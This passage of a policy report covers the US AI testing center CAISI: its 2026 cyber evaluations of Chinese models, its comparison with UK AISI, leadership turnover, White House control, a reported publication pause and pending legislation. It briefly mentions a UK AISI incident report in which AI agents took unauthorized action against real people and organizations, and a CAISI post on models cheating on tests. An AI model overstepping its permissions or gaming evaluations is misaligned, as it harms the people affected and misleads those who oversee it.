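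The records covered o1, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which the institute had tested in 2024. The center described them as historical data, so it probably still had the institute's test records. It was learning from them a year later.

### Kimi K3 and the comparison with UK AISI

The center's known joint exercise with UK AISI in 2026 was a test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July. The two bodies published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not published the model's weights by then, and the testers ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

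Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is running the model's own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never managed and the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In CAISI's own assessment, published six days earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores, so the test settings were probably somewhat different.

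The testers also used The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has known weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a success shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected company, but doesn't show that it can attack a well-guarded one.

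In July 2026, UK AISI published a cyber comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had also tested. UK AISI used both cyber ranges and separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. CAISI's reports on the two models include no range test. The public record therefore shows that CAISI can take part in a range test, but not that it could run one without British help.

UK AISI also published more about its methods and mistakes. In the summer it released optstop, a free tool that saves computing time by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. It also released a technical report on an incident in its own laboratory, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during 122 test runs with seven models. The center was similarly open about its own errors in its post on cheating, though those were much less serious.

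The center's reports on individual models are about as detailed as UK AISI's and sometimes cover more subjects. UK AISI publishes a wider range of work, as expected given its much larger budget.

### Another NIST division's test platform

NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division opened a testbed called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it grades models in selected fields. It is meant for researchers who want a trustworthy measure of performance. Its hidden questions have the same advantage as PortBench's, and contributions from outside researchers could extend it to subjects in which NIST has few experts. The known descriptions do not mention removing safeguards, searching for dangerous abilities or testing unreleased models, so the platform adds to NIST's testing capacity but would not replace CAISI.

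### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table compares the o1 report with the center's three known evaluations of 2026.

| | o1 (2024) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | GLM-5.2 (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | United States | China | China | China |
| Access before release | Yes | No | No | No, but results came before the weights |
| Domains | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, safeguards | Cyber |
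| Detail published | Long technical report, with US cyber results for each task | Scores, costs and a summary of the method | 21 pages of scores, settings and methods | Short preliminary report |
| Time from release to report | 13 days | Unconfirmed | 31 days | 7 days |

CAISI clearly kept the institute's skill in testing agents. In 2024 the institute ran its cyber tests with Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software, and gave models tools in a loop of commands and results. CAISI still used Inspect and the same kind of loop in 2026. It has also added harder benchmarks, a better way to combine scores, automated hijacking attacks and a search for cheating, which make it more capable in these areas than the institute was.

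Changes in biology testing are harder to judge. In 2024 the institute measured how well o1 handled practical research questions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI checked only whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI may have good reasons to keep such results secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether it could still measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. The center has published no comparable test of a model's chemical weapons knowledge either.

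In 2024, the institute tested whether o1 could improve other machine learning models, an early sign of whether AI could speed up its own development. The center's later published reports cover software engineering but not this ability. The center may still run such tests privately.

The largest gap concerns unreleased American models. By May 2026 NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, but only five reports on named models are known from that period, two of them from 2024. NIST's list of publications omits the Kimi K2 report, so there may be others. Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports in June that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out the following month, but no evaluation of a named model is known to have appeared since the center became CAISSI.

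## Who directs the center and what it publishes

The center has had no permanent director since July 2026, and press reports indicate that White House officials have shared control of it since about April. The center still issues guidance, despite reports that it has stopped publishing, but it is not known to have published an evaluation of a named model since late July. Its last report on an American model came out in 2024, long before the White House reportedly ordered a pause.

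### The directors since Elizabeth Kelly

| Period | Head of the center | Background |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | White House |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No director known | – |
| April 2026, for four days | Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term |
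| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Director of NIST; former engineering dean at Purdue University |

The fourteen-month gap after Kelly left is longer than anyone's time in the job. In June 2025 Burkhardt listed seven leadership changes at NIST, including an acting chief safety officer, but no head for the center. NIST's March 2026 slides name only the chief of staff, Andrew Kane. Someone may have held the post without an announcement, but when the first DeepSeek evaluation came out in September 2025, Lutnick presented the results.

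NIST, the center's parent agency, also had only a temporary head. Axios (2025) calculated that Burkhardt could serve as acting director for 210 days, until about August 2025. NIST's *Our Leadership Team* still listed him as acting director in March 2026. The law lets acting officials stay longer while the Senate considers a nominee, which may explain why he kept the title. Raman took over NIST on 30 June 2026.

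### Why Burns and Fall left

The Commerce Department has not given a specific reason for dropping Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to the article, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. The article originally reported that Burns would leave the center, and a note at the end records the change.

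According to MeriTalk's summary of Washington Post reporting, the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that he was in the job for four days.

The Post's explanation is plausible. Burns's most recent employer was Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk the month before. The Commerce Department must have known where he had worked. If the White House found out only afterwards, the department had not cleared the appointment with the officials who could reverse it.

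Fall resigned on 20 July. The department gave no reason in its statement, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been NIST's director for only three weeks, so he must have started reviewing candidates almost as soon as he took the job, which fits the claim that the appointment was temporary. But in April the department had called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement Mitchell quotes doesn't mention a temporary term.

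No other explanation is known, even from unnamed sources. But the administration had recently left the center out of some of its AI work. Earlier in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the center, NDTV reported.

The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Raman was still filling in more than three months later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. No later appointment is known.

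### How control moved towards the White House

Formally, the center's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. In October 2026, however, Reuters relayed a report by the news website The Information in which a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. That would date the invitation to about April, the month in which Burns started and left.

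A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supports this account. Budd's office wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, more than three months before The Information described their role, and asked them to "continue to allow" the center to do its work. Lutnick received only a copy. Budd evidently believed that the other two men had the power to decide.

The Information also reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official, said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the *Associated Press* story of 8 November, two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name.

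One story cites unnamed current officials, and the other cites unnamed former officials. Together they are fairly good evidence that the White House now gives the center's leaders instructions. The names of the three officials are still undisclosed. Whether they moved is unconfirmed, and the stories are not evidence that anyone has changed jobs.

The center has a staff of about twenty. If three senior people left for the White House, it would lose roughly a seventh of its staff, including some of those best able to run it. If they stayed at NIST but took instructions from the White House, the center would keep their skills, but Raman might not know what those instructions were.

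Later in November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Officials confirmed the change, but the reason comes from an unnamed person, who said Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, over how to oversee the leading models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Davies has taken over his reported share in managing the center.

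Kratsios remains in his post. In July 2025 he wanted NIST to concentrate on producing measurement standards, after which industry could "do all the evals that they ever imagined", FedScoop reported. In January 2026 he told a House hearing that the center should focus on what NIST is really good at. The center has signed three more testing agreements since then, despite his preference for standards.

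### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created another body to work on White House AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. None of the six comes from the Commerce Department.

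The Force has 120 days to develop recommendations, after which its work could be extended or transferred, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Counting from the announcement, the term ends on 1 February 2027. The Force is to review how AI companies report breaches and to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which the center also covers.

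The Super Intelligence Force's authority over the center is unclear. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether the new role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The Force could recommend a larger role for the center, or give some of the center's work to another agency.

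The White House may not be a steadier manager than the Commerce Department. Trump's AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, both left their posts in 2026. The Force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Stephen Miller held her job by the time Cairncross was fired.

### Has the center stopped publishing?

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's June order on cyber testing. The Journal cited unnamed sources.

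Budd's letter cites that article for the claim, so it is not independent confirmation. The letter is also worded more cautiously than its press release. It asks the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", while the release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), treats the halt as established.

The dates of the center's known releases give a more complicated picture.

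| Kind of publication | Last known before 9 June 2026 | Known releases since |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a named American model | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None |
| Report on a named Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | GLM-5.2, 17 July; Kimi K3, 23 July |
| Guidance | NIST AI 800-4, March 2026 | Incident practices, 16 October; draft on measuring uplift, 24 November |

When the reported pause began, the center had not published a report devoted to an American model for almost eighteen months. The June instruction therefore cannot have caused that gap, though it may have prolonged it. The center's reports on Chinese models have still included American models for comparison.

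Two reports on Chinese models came out in the six weeks or so after the Journal's article, the second after Fall had resigned. Perhaps the pause covered only American models, or the White House made exceptions. Trump's AI Action Plan separately tells NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", and NIST reminded its advisers of this in March. In July the administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies, which gave it a reason to want their models' weaknesses made public.

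No report on a named model is known after 23 July. The gap is suspicious given the earlier instruction, but not conclusive. At least four months passed between the Kimi K2 report of December 2025 and the next one, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is nearly as long as the gap from July to early December. Without more money, NIST expected only about one evaluation report a quarter.

**Guidance.** The *Associated Press* report on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad if taken literally. The center published its incident practices with the NSA and CISA three weeks before the article and released the draft on uplift two weeks after it. Since July, the center has published guidance but no evaluations, which matches what Kratsios has said NIST should concentrate on, though nobody has shown that he ordered it.

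According to the same article, unnamed members of Congress asked in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. The center had published its Kimi K3 report less than six weeks earlier, so their question makes more sense if they were thinking of American models or of the instruction in June. No public answer is known, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the center.

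### Results that only developers and agencies see

Testing may continue during a pause in public reports, because the center can still send developers their results in confidence. NIST's slides from March also describe distributing the TRAINS Taskforce's findings to national security agencies. Developers and agencies can act on a result more directly than the public can, and some findings, such as a working method of attack, would be dangerous to publish.

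A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed the drawback. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on new Anthropic models because of their cyber capabilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", Mitchell reported in July.

The statement is useful evidence that the center was still testing American safeguards, and on a matter of immediate importance to the government, but it comes from the company being tested. The center's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it attached conditions or found remaining weaknesses. Developers can quote only the favorable results, which would be harder if the center published even a short summary of each test.

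### Less independence or more influence?

Most of the named critics of the White House's role come from research and civil rights organizations. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on model safety. Other critics, unnamed in the article, fear that officials could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry.

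Budd also wants the findings published, but for a different reason. He argues that they help American researchers and companies and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not object to Kratsios and Cairncross having authority over the center, and he supported it working alongside the NSA.

Fewer supporters of the move have been named. The White House official quoted by The Information wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The Associated Press mentions other, unnamed people who think being near Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

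Their argument has some merit. A test result is of little use to the government if the people deciding whether to restrict a model never see it. The center was left out of the June order on cyber testing and Gold Eagle, so its place inside NIST had not given it much influence. Its independence within the Commerce Department was already limited, since Lutnick is a political appointee and used the DeepSeek evaluation to claim American dominance.

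The argument about money is weaker. Congress appropriates the center's funds to NIST, and lending officials to the White House doesn't change the amount. The President requested a large increase for 2027 before any of these reports appeared. White House support could help in negotiations with Congress, but the new majority may be less inclined to fund a body that answers to Trump's staff.

Both readings could be true, since the center could gain influence over decisions inside the government while the public learns less about the models. The best test of its independence would be a published result that embarrasses the administration or a favored company. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro came close, since it found the Chinese model cheaper to use than its nearest American rival on most benchmarks. The center published it on 1 May, probably after Lutnick had invited the two White House officials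 in, so their involvement did not at first stop it from publishing an awkward finding.

### A center without a statute

All these changes were possible because no law establishes the center. The administration can replace its director without Senate approval, leave the job empty, or stop its reports. Congress can object, but it has no statute to enforce.

The main bill to change this comes from Representative Jay Obernolte. At the January 2026 hearing, he said it was unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency to do much the same work, according to MeriTalk. Kratsios agreed that putting the center into law was important. At the time, Obernolte planned to do this in a broader "Great American AI Act", AIP reported.

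The separate bill that the House science committee advanced in June is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, though a line at the end still calls it the Center for AI *Standards* and Innovation. The center would:

- test American models under voluntary agreements, for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among others;
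- evaluate models from foreign adversaries and compare them with American ones;
- support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards;
- hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the Vice President's.

It would have no power to regulate. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 and would expire five years after becoming law.

Most of the events of 2025 and 2026 could have happened under this bill too.

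| What happened | What H.R. 9363 would change |
|---|---|
| Fourteen months without a known director | The Secretary would have to appoint the first director within three months; no deadline for later vacancies |
| The removal of Burns | Nothing; the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| White House officials taking part in management | The center would belong to NIST by law, but the bill does not forbid lending staff |
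| Absence from White House decisions | The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send advice directly to the National Security Council |
| The reported pause in publication | The director would decide whether to publish, but would not have to |

The official wanted the center's leaders closer to the President's staff. The provision in the bill that best addresses this is the right to take part in White House decisions, which could give the leaders influence there while they stay at NIST.

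The bill is weakest on publication. The director "may" release an evaluation, and releases should go through NIST's usual internal review where practicable, which offers some protection against political editing. But the center could publish information from a company only with that company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. Developers would probably share more on these terms. They might also argue that a test of an unreleased model reveals confidential information, which would give them a say over the report. The center would need no one's consent to report on a Chinese model with published weights. The bill could therefore make permanent the present pattern of detailed reports on Chinese models and very few on American ones.

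A bipartisan Senate bill on AI standards would create a testbed program and a prize competition, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) and Todd Young (R-Ind.) apparently sponsor the bill. Whether the current version would also establish the center in law is unconfirmed.

### What the new Congress could change

H.R. 9363 is not known to have moved beyond the committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it expires and someone has to introduce it again. The Democrats will then control the committees, so Obernolte will need their support to get a new version considered. He may well get it, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, has already said she would have backed his $100 million amendment.

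A Democratic majority could rewrite the bill to require publication, perhaps with exceptions for classified details and unreleased models, and to give the director a fixed term. Trump could veto either change, and his administration has resisted binding rules on AI. In January, Kratsios supported a center focused on standards, but he may not support a law that forces the White House to allow publication of unwelcome results.

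Committee chairs will be able to act more quickly. They can call Raman and Kratsios to testify, demand the June instruction if it exists in writing, and ask which officials now work for the White House. In the annual spending bill, they could make the center's money conditional on regular public reports, or forbid NIST to spend that money on staff working elsewhere. The President can veto a spending bill too, but that would also block the rest of the budget in it.
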